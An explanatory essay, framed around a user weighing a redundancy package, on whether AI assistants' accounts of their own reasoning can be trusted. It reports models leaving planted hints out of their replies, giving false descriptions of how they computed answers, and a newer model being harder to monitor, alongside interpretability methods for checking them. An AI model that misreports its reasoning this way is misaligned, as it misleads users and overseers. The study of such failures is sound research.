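Young also compared the chains of thought with the final replies that users see. Based on a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress this information in their replies, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have been too short to mention the hint. Either way, a user who saw only the replies would usually not have learned about it.

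DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hint and the scoring method, so Maria could not use any single figure to decide how far to trust her assistant.

Newer models aren't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder for others to detect from signs such as its chain of thought.

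### Accounts that help people predict a model

Planting hints reveals only whether a model's account leaves out a factor that the tester chose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that such tests become less informative as models get better at ignoring hints. That may be true of the most advanced models, although hints still changed about a third of the answers in Young's study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

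In their experiment, a model judges a case described in words, such as whether a particular employee is likely to leave the company, and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a real case that differs in no more than two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

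gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations mislead the observer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as the explanations written for users.

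An explanation could help an observer because it is sensible, even if it reveals nothing specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain from explanations fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. It also fell for the other four families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that a different model could supply.

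Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer who read one made the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Gains were smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest for diabetes predictions, at 42.8%. Maria's question involves her values as well as facts about employment, so her assistant's account may be less informative than the overall figures suggest. The experiments also used yes-or-no questions based on tidy tables, which are much simpler than a request for career advice.

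These accounts help people too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked participants to predict how GPT-4, presented as a "robot", would answer follow-up questions about general knowledge. Seeing its explanations made their predictions more accurate. In a larger test where language models made the predictions, rationales written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought. For a weaker predicting model, accuracy rose by an average of 31.5 percentage points with rationales and 30.2 with chains of thought. A text can therefore be informative about an answer without having helped produce it.

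These results are compatible with the failures in the hint experiments. An explanation that names Maria's age and the uncertain job market may help her predict the assistant's advice in most similar cases, even if it leaves out the early-retirement note, which matters only when someone changes or removes it.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Maria could ask, "What would have had to be different for you to say no?" The assistant can reply with a counterfactual without searching for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' own counterfactuals are correct.

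The researchers used small tables that contained every combination of values for two to four features, such as a person's age and education. Seven models predicted an outcome for each row, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. Because the researchers had each model's prediction for every possible row, they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then asked each model to propose such a change, and asked it to predict the outcome for the altered case in a fresh conversation.

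When the request didn't mention the size of the change, the counterfactuals usually reversed the prediction but changed the inputs far more than necessary. On the income data, 97% reversed the prediction, but across all models and datasets, fewer than 3% matched the smallest sufficient change. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house seem worth more than 1.5 million dollars, in 46% of cases it chose the largest value of every feature: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such answers reveal almost nothing about how large a change the model needs to alter its prediction.

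When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most counterfactuals changed too little to reverse the prediction. On the income data, only 36% reversed it. Exact matches rose to about 15% overall, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Random variation doesn't explain the failures. In a check on one model, 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

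The assistant might tell Maria to refuse if the package were worth nothing, which is true but useless. Or it might tell her to refuse if the package were worth eleven months' pay instead of twelve, when it would still advise her to accept. The second error is worse because she could use that figure in negotiations with her employer. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may do better, but she can check any such claim by changing the figure and asking again in a new conversation.

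### Stories about the person

An adviser's account may also contain claims about the user. Maria's assistant might write that she seems worn out and ready for a change. Such a claim doesn't explain why the model gave its advice, and it may rest on very little evidence.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, studied claims of this kind in 14,922 explanations of personal sensing data. The data came from three groups of American college students and included phone and activity records and the students' own mood reports. The researchers picked out days when someone had moved less, slept less or reported a lower mood than usual, and asked three small language models to explain why. One prompt asked only for an explanation, while the other told the model to keep to the evidence, mention missing data and separate observation from inference.

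A judging model then checked each explanation against 16 questions, such as whether it named a cause or inferred a psychological state that the data didn't support. The score is the share of questions on which the explanation went too far. With the simple prompt, the averages for the three groups were 0.168, 0.139 and 0.142, or between two and three kinds of overreach per explanation. Unsupported causes were the most common problem, followed by excessive confidence. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept events in order, but then gave stress, fatigue or social withdrawal as the reason.

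The stricter prompt lowered the averages by 37% to 42%, leaving them between 0.083 and 0.098. Zhu and colleagues note that even careful wording such as "may suggest stress" goes too far if nothing in the data indicates stress.

Giving the models more information had mixed effects. In two groups, overreach fell when the models also received details such as location and the academic calendar. In the third, whose records included the students' own classes and deadlines, the score hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest when there is enough detail to make a story convincing but not enough to show that it is true. Maria's 40 facts could easily fit that description. Her husband's illness, her mortgage and the note about retirement suggest that she is tired and wants to stop work, but nobody has asked her.

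The exact scores call for some caution, since two of the researchers independently rated 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind leading assistants. The study compared the explanations with evidence about the students, not with the model's workings, so it didn't test whether the explanations were faithful.

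### What readers do with the reasons

An explanation should help Maria accept good advice and reject bad advice. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that explanations can increase reliance on a system without improving the decisions people make with it.

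Most experiments with language models have had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanations still improved overall performance, because people followed correct advice more often. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time. At these rates, people would reach the right decision in 63.9% of cases without explanations and 67.2% with them, but they would reach it in 80% by accepting everything. The gain comes from people accepting more advice, so it shrinks as the adviser becomes less reliable, and the explanations don't help Maria recognise when the advice she receives is wrong.

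Seeing an AI's reasoning may even lead people to disregard knowledge that the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had information about personality fit that they knew the AI did not have. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Maria is in a similar position, since she knows things about her job and marriage that no stored note contains.

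One possible cause is that readers treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests based on earlier work. The small difference between brief and extensive reasoning fits this idea, because the presence of reasons seems to have mattered more than the amount.

The way a system presents its reasons can make some difference to how well people spot its wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers that participants judged correct were actually wrong. The share was 41.9% when participants saw the model's reasoning, 43.6% when they saw a summary of it, and lowest when they saw points both for and against the answer. The percentages depend on how many wrong answers the test contained, but the comparison suggests that Maria should ask for the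 best case against accepting as well as the reasons for it.

Links to evidence have a less certain effect. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an answer about scientific papers to its supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the answers. With so few participants, it could have missed a moderate change.

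### Using an account as a list of claims to check

The best argument for self-accounts is that they give people specific claims to test. Maria's assistant might write: "Since you are thinking about retiring early, and people of 58 often struggle to keep their jobs after refusing a package, you should accept." She can reject the first claim immediately and look for employment statistics on the second. A bare "yes" would have given her nothing to check. If the claims prove true, they can help to justify the advice even if the model reached it in some other way.

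A self-account can also reduce the work of finding out what influenced the model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' own explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and different models were inconsistent in describing how they had scored each feature's importance. Methods that repeatedly altered the input were much more reliable but required many more queries. Teofili and colleagues therefore used the models' explanations to choose which alterations to try first. This combined method produced explanations about as good as those from the more reliable methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

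At about 350 runs for each version of Maria's record, testing all 40 facts separately would take 14,350 runs. If the assistant names three facts in its account, testing only those would take 1,400.

This saving is risky because the account may have omitted the fact that mattered most. The tester can reduce the risk by deleting all 37 unnamed facts at once in one more set of 350 runs. If the answer changes, the account has left out something important. If it doesn't, some of those facts may still matter, because their effects could have cancelled out.

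## Evidence from inside the model, and models built to be explained

Tests that delete one of Maria's facts measure only changes in the assistant's output, which includes its written reasons. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the computation between input and output. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*, and it computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's list at the final layer. If the assistant treats Maria as someone who wants to retire, some pattern in these numbers should reflect that.

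### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for retirement plans, a researcher could collect conversations with users who did and didn't plan to retire, record the model's activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

P(plans to retire) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the fitted numbers, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new conversations, the activations contain information about retirement plans.

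A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The note about early retirement is in Maria's context, so a probe would probably detect it even if it had no effect on the advice. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes detected features that a model didn't use in its predictions. Probes have also recovered information accurately from randomised representations, which suggests that a probe's accuracy can come partly from the probe itself.

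### Interventions on activations

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations that represent it and see whether the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first have identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the activations representing Texas with those representing California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model was therefore using the intermediate step, although the researchers also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside it.

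Interventions can push a model into states it never reaches in ordinary use. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to apply six times the normal activity to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. An effect at that strength shows that the activity can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what that activity does at normal levels.

### Sparse autoencoders

Before changing a pattern, researchers have to find it. Individual neurons are usually poor candidates because each one responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of patterns, called *features*, using only a few at a time. In a common version, training minimises:

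‖h − Σ aᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Each vᵢ is a feature and aᵢ is its strength. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second penalises using many features at once.

Researchers label the autoencoder's features by reading passages in which a feature is active and deciding what they have in common, so the label is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues, using a related method, found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, because the model was doing addition there too. In one citation, it was using addition to work out the year of publication from the journal's volume number, 36, and its founding date. A label based only on arithmetic problems would have been too narrow.

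The set of features can also depend on chance. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different features, and partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. Their company, Guide Labs, builds an alternative, so they have a reason to stress such problems. Even so, a feature labelled "retirement" in Maria's assistant would need testing on other conversations, because it might respond to pensions in general or to any user over 55.

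### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced whole computations with a *replacement model*, which uses 30 million features to approximate the original model. For a given prompt, they graphed how the features influenced one another, then tested the main links by intervening on the original.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel:

1. One estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a total near 92.
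2. The other worked out the last digit. A feature that acts like an entry in an addition table combined the final 6 and 9 to give a number ending in 5.

Together, the parallel calculations produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers checked the graph for this longer conversation and found the same parallel calculations.

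The model's description is a good justification, since anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is 95, but it is false as an explanation of how the model reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but acquired its method of adding through the adjustment of its weights.

In a medical example, the model's account did match what the researchers found inside it. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances and then gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before it answered, although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion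 changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead.

This was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues stress that the examples they present are their successes. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of the computation. The graphs also include *error nodes* for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce, and they don't show how the model chooses which earlier tokens to draw on. For a question as open as Maria's, researchers could easily end up with no usable graph.

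### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a particular kind of information: concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, now and at later tokens. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

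J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output.

For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions redirected the answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

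A further test shows how a probe can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the hidden intermediate concepts in 90 such questions and split each probe into two parts. The part made up of lens words accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens words fixed. So most of what the probes detected had little effect on the answer by itself.

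Whether the model uses a lens word also depends on the task. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked it to name a famous author in that language or to continue the text. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

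Anthropic carried out this research on its own models and then invited outside reactions, which Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He also gives a reason to expect activations to contain unused information. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves both "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which will matter.

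Nanda expects the lens to be good for suggesting hypotheses but to miss important things and produce many false positives. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised computations may bypass the words it detects. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache connect this limit to the addition example. A model might be able to report some of the contents of its computation but not its method, much as people can't describe how they recognise a face.

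### What a model registers about the user

The same method can reveal assessments of a user that the model hasn't written down. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and said the pain was gone. Before the model reached the user's request, the lens showed "safe" and "maximum" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. In nine prompts where someone mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high while the model was still processing the message.

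These reactions were much weaker or absent in the version of the model that Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant. For the Tylenol prompts, that version's lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses. In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors describe the difference as a shift from representing properties of the user to representing the assistant's possible reactions. If they are right, a lens on Maria's conversation might reveal the assistant's reactions to her situation more readily than what it has recorded about her.

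Suppose the lens showed "tired" and "retire" as the assistant processed the note about her husband's heart condition. This would suggest that the assistant had made an assessment its written reasons might omit. A researcher would still have to swap or remove those words to test whether they influenced the "yes".

The lens also lists words without showing how they relate to each other. It might show "sister", "retirement" and "early" but not who wants to retire, which is what the assistant's memory got wrong. Only someone with the model's weights can use the lens, so Maria would depend on the developer to run it.

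### Rudin's case for interpretable models

All these methods examine a model that its developers didn't design for inspection. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on such models for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation fitted to a complex model can't match it for every input, because then it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original.
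2. The explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and the people relying on it may not know which.
3. For tables of data with meaningful columns, simpler models are often about as accurate as complex ones.
4. Developers should therefore use an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions whenever one performs as well.

Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. The Rashomon effect supports her third step, since a large set of equally accurate models may well include a simple one.

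Her first point also applies to the replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used, which departs from the original model in places marked by error nodes. Researchers can partly answer this criticism by intervening on the original model, but this tests only the links they choose.

The main objection for an adviser like Maria's is that its input is free text rather than a table. She can describe her situation in her own words, paste in the employer's letter and ask a follow-up question about her pension. No short list of rules can handle that. But Rudin's idea of interpretability also includes neural networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. To test whether a large language model can be constrained in a similar way, developers can try to build one.

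### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs announced such a model in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B* and described it fully that August in the paper by Madsen and colleagues. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls the model the largest publicly available language model interpretable by design.

To build it, the developers first created a vocabulary of concepts. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model tag each passage. They grouped and filtered the resulting tags, about 500 million in all, into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical topics and tones of voice. They then trained an annotator to label the training corpus with these concepts. When they checked the annotations, they counted one as successful if the concept was at least minimally present in the passage. This lenient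 standard helps catch minor topics, but it also lets in marginal ones.

Steerling-8B processes text through ordinary layers up to a final list of activations. In a standard model, these activations directly determine each possible token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In Steerling-8B they first pass through a concept layer, which estimates how strongly each concept is present. The logit of a token y is then a sum:

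logit(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

The term φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and the residual ρ(y) is the part the concepts don't explain. The sum is exact, but it would be useless if the residual made up nearly all of it, so training penalises a large residual. The layer also includes concepts without labels, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* notes that these typically far outnumber the labelled ones.

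Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in hidden tokens rather than only to predict the next one. An input with one of Maria's notes blanked out would therefore resemble its training data, which avoids one of the problems with SHAP.

### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* for a particular kind of explanation if its training produces models that meet five conditions. The table applies these conditions to a concept labelled "retirement planning".

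| Condition | Requirement | For "retirement planning" |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the output | The logit of "yes" depends on it directly |
| Agreement | The stated contribution predicts the effect of changing the concept | If it contributes 0.9, removing it lowers the logit by about 0.9 |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the changes used in the test | Testers keep its strength within the range seen in practice |
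| Interpretation | The label accurately describes what the concept encodes | It responds to retirement planning and carries no hidden extra information |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | The residual contributes little to "yes" |

An explanation agrees with an intervention if the logit change it predicted, Δ̂, is within a tolerance ξ of the actual change, Δ, so that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. Because Steerling-8B adds up the concepts' contributions, this difference is zero by design when someone edits the concept layer.

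Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect. A model can satisfy all three and still mislead its users if it fails on interpretation or coverage, which concern meaning. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's stated contribution would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but users reading the label would miss part of the reason for that effect.

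A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised a related worry that rewarding a model for matching labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The additive design largely answers this for the final step, since each concept's contribution is part of the logit. But the earlier layers could still learn to pass other information through a well-labelled concept, and the exact sum doesn't prevent that.

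### Results and outside tests

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion more with extra code and mathematics. Madsen and colleagues report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with scale, and the models' concepts became easier to interpret as computation increased.

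These are the developer's own results and come from models that are small by current standards. DeepSeek-V4 has about 200 times as many weights as Steerling-8B and was trained on about 24 times as many tokens. The trend is encouraging for larger models, but nobody knows whether it would hold at that scale. Benchmark averages are also weak evidence about career advice.

Other papers test whether the concepts control the output. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), suppressing a group of related concepts reduced the probability of words associated with that group almost to zero, and injecting the group raised it again. This supports the claim that the concepts affect what the model writes. The paper's comparison with other models is less clean, because it intervened in Steerling-8B's early layers but changed only the concept values in the others.

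Controlling which words appear is easier than correcting a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested several internal methods on Steerling-8B and a standard model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect. The study describes Steerling-8B's 33,732 labelled concepts as medical, whereas the developers describe a general library, so I would treat its account of the model with some caution. If the conclusion holds, then even if someone found a bad concept behind Maria's advice, adjusting it might not produce good advice.

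### A concept-level account of Maria's advice

Suppose Maria's assistant had a concept layer like this one. To explain why it answered "yes" rather than "no", it could report how much each concept added to the difference between the two logits. These figures are invented:

| Concept | Contribution to "yes" over "no" |
|---|---|
| Retirement planning | +0.90 |
| Job loss among older workers | +0.50 |
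| Mortgage debt | −0.30 |
| All other labelled concepts | −0.45 |
| Unlabelled concepts and residual | +0.20 |
| **Total** | **+0.85** |

If "yes" and "no" are the only likely first words, a total of 0.85 gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Removing the retirement concept would reduce the total to −0.05 and the probability to 49%. The contribution that nobody can label would then matter a good deal, since also removing it would reduce the probability to 44%.

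This table has separate entries for the risk of Maria losing her job and for an assumed wish to retire, so she could see that the larger one is based on a plan to retire that she doesn't have. LIME and SHAP could not show her this.

But a concept's label names only a topic, so Maria couldn't tell from it which claim about that topic the model had learned. "Job loss among older workers" could mean that people who refuse a package usually lose their jobs soon afterwards, or that older people who accept one struggle to find work. The second would be a reason to refuse, so the concept's positive contribution would be puzzling. A label could also be incomplete, as "sports" was. A retirement concept, for example, might include the assumption that wives give up work to care for sick husbands.

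The table doesn't explain why a concept was active either. The ordinary layers before the concept layer do most of the processing, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of it. Maria could try to trace a concept to a particular claim in the training data by asking for the passages that the model represents as most similar to its answer, but Madsen and colleagues say this search finds similarity, not influence.

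The retirement concept would not look like a malfunction either, because the note in Maria's record is about early retirement and the model would be right to connect it with that topic. To find the mistake, she would need to hide her notes one at a time to see which one raised the concept's contribution, then recognise that the note described her sister's plans. Deleting the note would be better than suppressing the concept, because she may want the assistant to use the concept when she asks about her pension.

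## Justifying advice when no person can read the evidence

Maria's assistant could rightly recommend the package based on a pattern across a million documents, such as accounts of redundancy from many countries and decades. Nobody could read them all, and no single account would reveal the pattern. Babic and colleagues would accept reliability and good reasons in place of an explanation, but here a person can check only some of the reasons, and the assistant may have no track record by which to judge its reliability.

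### The proposal for a "tool" AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) suggested that a very capable AI could explain its own advice. Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a charity that worked on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He compared two kinds of program that calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An *agent* then carries out the action, while a *tool* summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely effects and other actions that would also score well.

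Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, displays the best one and lets the driver change the settings. It isn't built to maximise anything in the world, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose. He expected a far more intelligent tool to show its reasoning just as openly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), replying for the charity in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that summarising the calculation is one of the hard parts. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game, the full answer to "Why?" is a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a numerical score for the position at the end of each. In another of his examples, a machine recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, and people can't even verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

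Yudkowsky argued that requiring the advice to be understandable creates new problems, because the designer must then specify what counts as a good explanation. If the program maximises the accuracy of what the user believes, it may favour forecasts that come true because the user hears them. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will soon die of it whatever he does. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead maximises how good the outcome is, it may tell the user something false that leads to that outcome.

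Karnofsky proposed a tool that would faithfully summarise its calculation and leave the decision to the user. His proposal applied only to programs in which programmers can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result. A language model has no separate list of scored options to summarise, and its description of its own calculation can be wrong. When Claude described how it had added 36 and 59, for example, the description didn't match the calculation inside it. Today's assistants leave the decision to the user, as his tool would, but they don't provide the faithful summary that was supposed to make the tool safe.

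In Yudkowsky's chess example, a player who doubts the pawn move can check it without examining the whole tree. He can propose the reply that worries him, see how the computer would answer it, and repeat this for a few other replies. Laboratories can likewise make the protein and test it. In both cases, people can gather evidence for the advice without following the calculation behind it.

### How a novice can judge an expert

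People already rely on doctors and lawyers whose evidence they can't assess. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could have good reason to trust one of two experts who disagree. Maria would be in this position if an employment lawyer told her to refuse the package. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
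- appraisals of the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments can help in two ways. Maria has *direct* justification if she has good reason to believe an argument's premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This works for premises about her mortgage, but not for what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, which a novice can't verify, such as a claim about how quickly people with her skills find work. She has *indirect* justification if the way an expert argues is a sign of expertise. For example, the lawyer might rebut every point the assistant makes, while the assistant fails to answer any of the lawyer's.

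Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, since well-coached witnesses give them too. They are an even poorer sign in a language model, which can produce a polished answer to any objection within seconds. A model will probably reply even when it has no good answer, so Maria would have to judge whether the reply met the objection, which may itself take expertise.

Credentials rest on the judgement of people who have already shown they know the subject. An AI model's nearest equivalents are scores on professional exams and other standard tests. A person who passes a law exam has usually learned much more about the law than the exam tests, but a model might do well because its training data contained similar questions. The same mark is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would handle Maria's contract.

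Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Maria can find out who owns her assistant and how the owner makes money, but it is much harder to find out whether those interests affected its training. A developer that wants customers to return has a reason to reward agreeable answers, even though the assistant itself has no career to protect. If every developer does this, comparing assistants won't expose the bias. Goldman makes the same point about biases that affect a whole profession.

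### Agreement between models

Maria could put her question to several assistants and count the answers. Suppose assistants X and Y both recommend accepting, and let H be the claim that she should. By Bayes' rule, their answers multiply the odds of H by

[P(X says yes | H) / P(X says yes | not H)] × [P(Y says yes | X says yes, H) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, not H)]

Say X recommends accepting 80% of good packages and 40% of bad ones. The first fraction is 2, so if H started with a probability of 50%, it now has 67%. The second fraction depends on how Y is related to X:

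| Relation of Y to X | Second fraction | Probability of H after both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 80/40 = 2 | 80% |
| Agrees with 95% of X's correct recommendations to accept and 85% of its wrong ones | 95/85 ≈ 1.12 | 69% |
| Always copies X | 100/100 = 1 | 67% |

Goldman uses this formula to show that a guru's blind followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A follower who agrees 40% of the time also adds none if he is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

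Rival assistants probably belong somewhere in the middle of the table. Their developers train them separately, but largely on the same public web. If forum posts exaggerate the risk of refusing a package, every model trained on them may do the same. Agreement among the assistants would then be like a rumour that Maria hears from four people who all got it from the same source.

Coady's *When experts disagree* rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose his guru carefully may be an exception to the principle, since his choice would be some evidence that the guru is reliable. Similarly, a developer might train a new model to imitate an older one because the older one did well in tests. The two models' agreement would still be weak evidence about Maria's case, because the new model would probably copy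 the older one's mistakes too.

An experiment with panels of AI judges gives some support to Goldman's view. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked panels to decide which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true. They instructed about half the judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and the rest to hold a false one. The judges read arguments for both statements, gave an answer and then discussed the question. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of seven that mixed models from three companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Using seven copies instead of three brought no significant improvement.

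The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come only from combining different models. Still, Maria would do better to ask another company's assistant than her own again.

### Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can judge some of an expert's past answers without being an expert, because many esoteric claims become easy to check later. In 2001, ordinary people couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else understands it.

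Google Maps builds this kind of track record every day, because drivers learn within the hour whether its estimate was right. Career advice can take years to test, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that gave it. Goldman argues that novices can trust the students of proven experts, since the students probably learned the same methods. An older model's record gives people less reason to trust its successor, because retraining can change what the model relies on.

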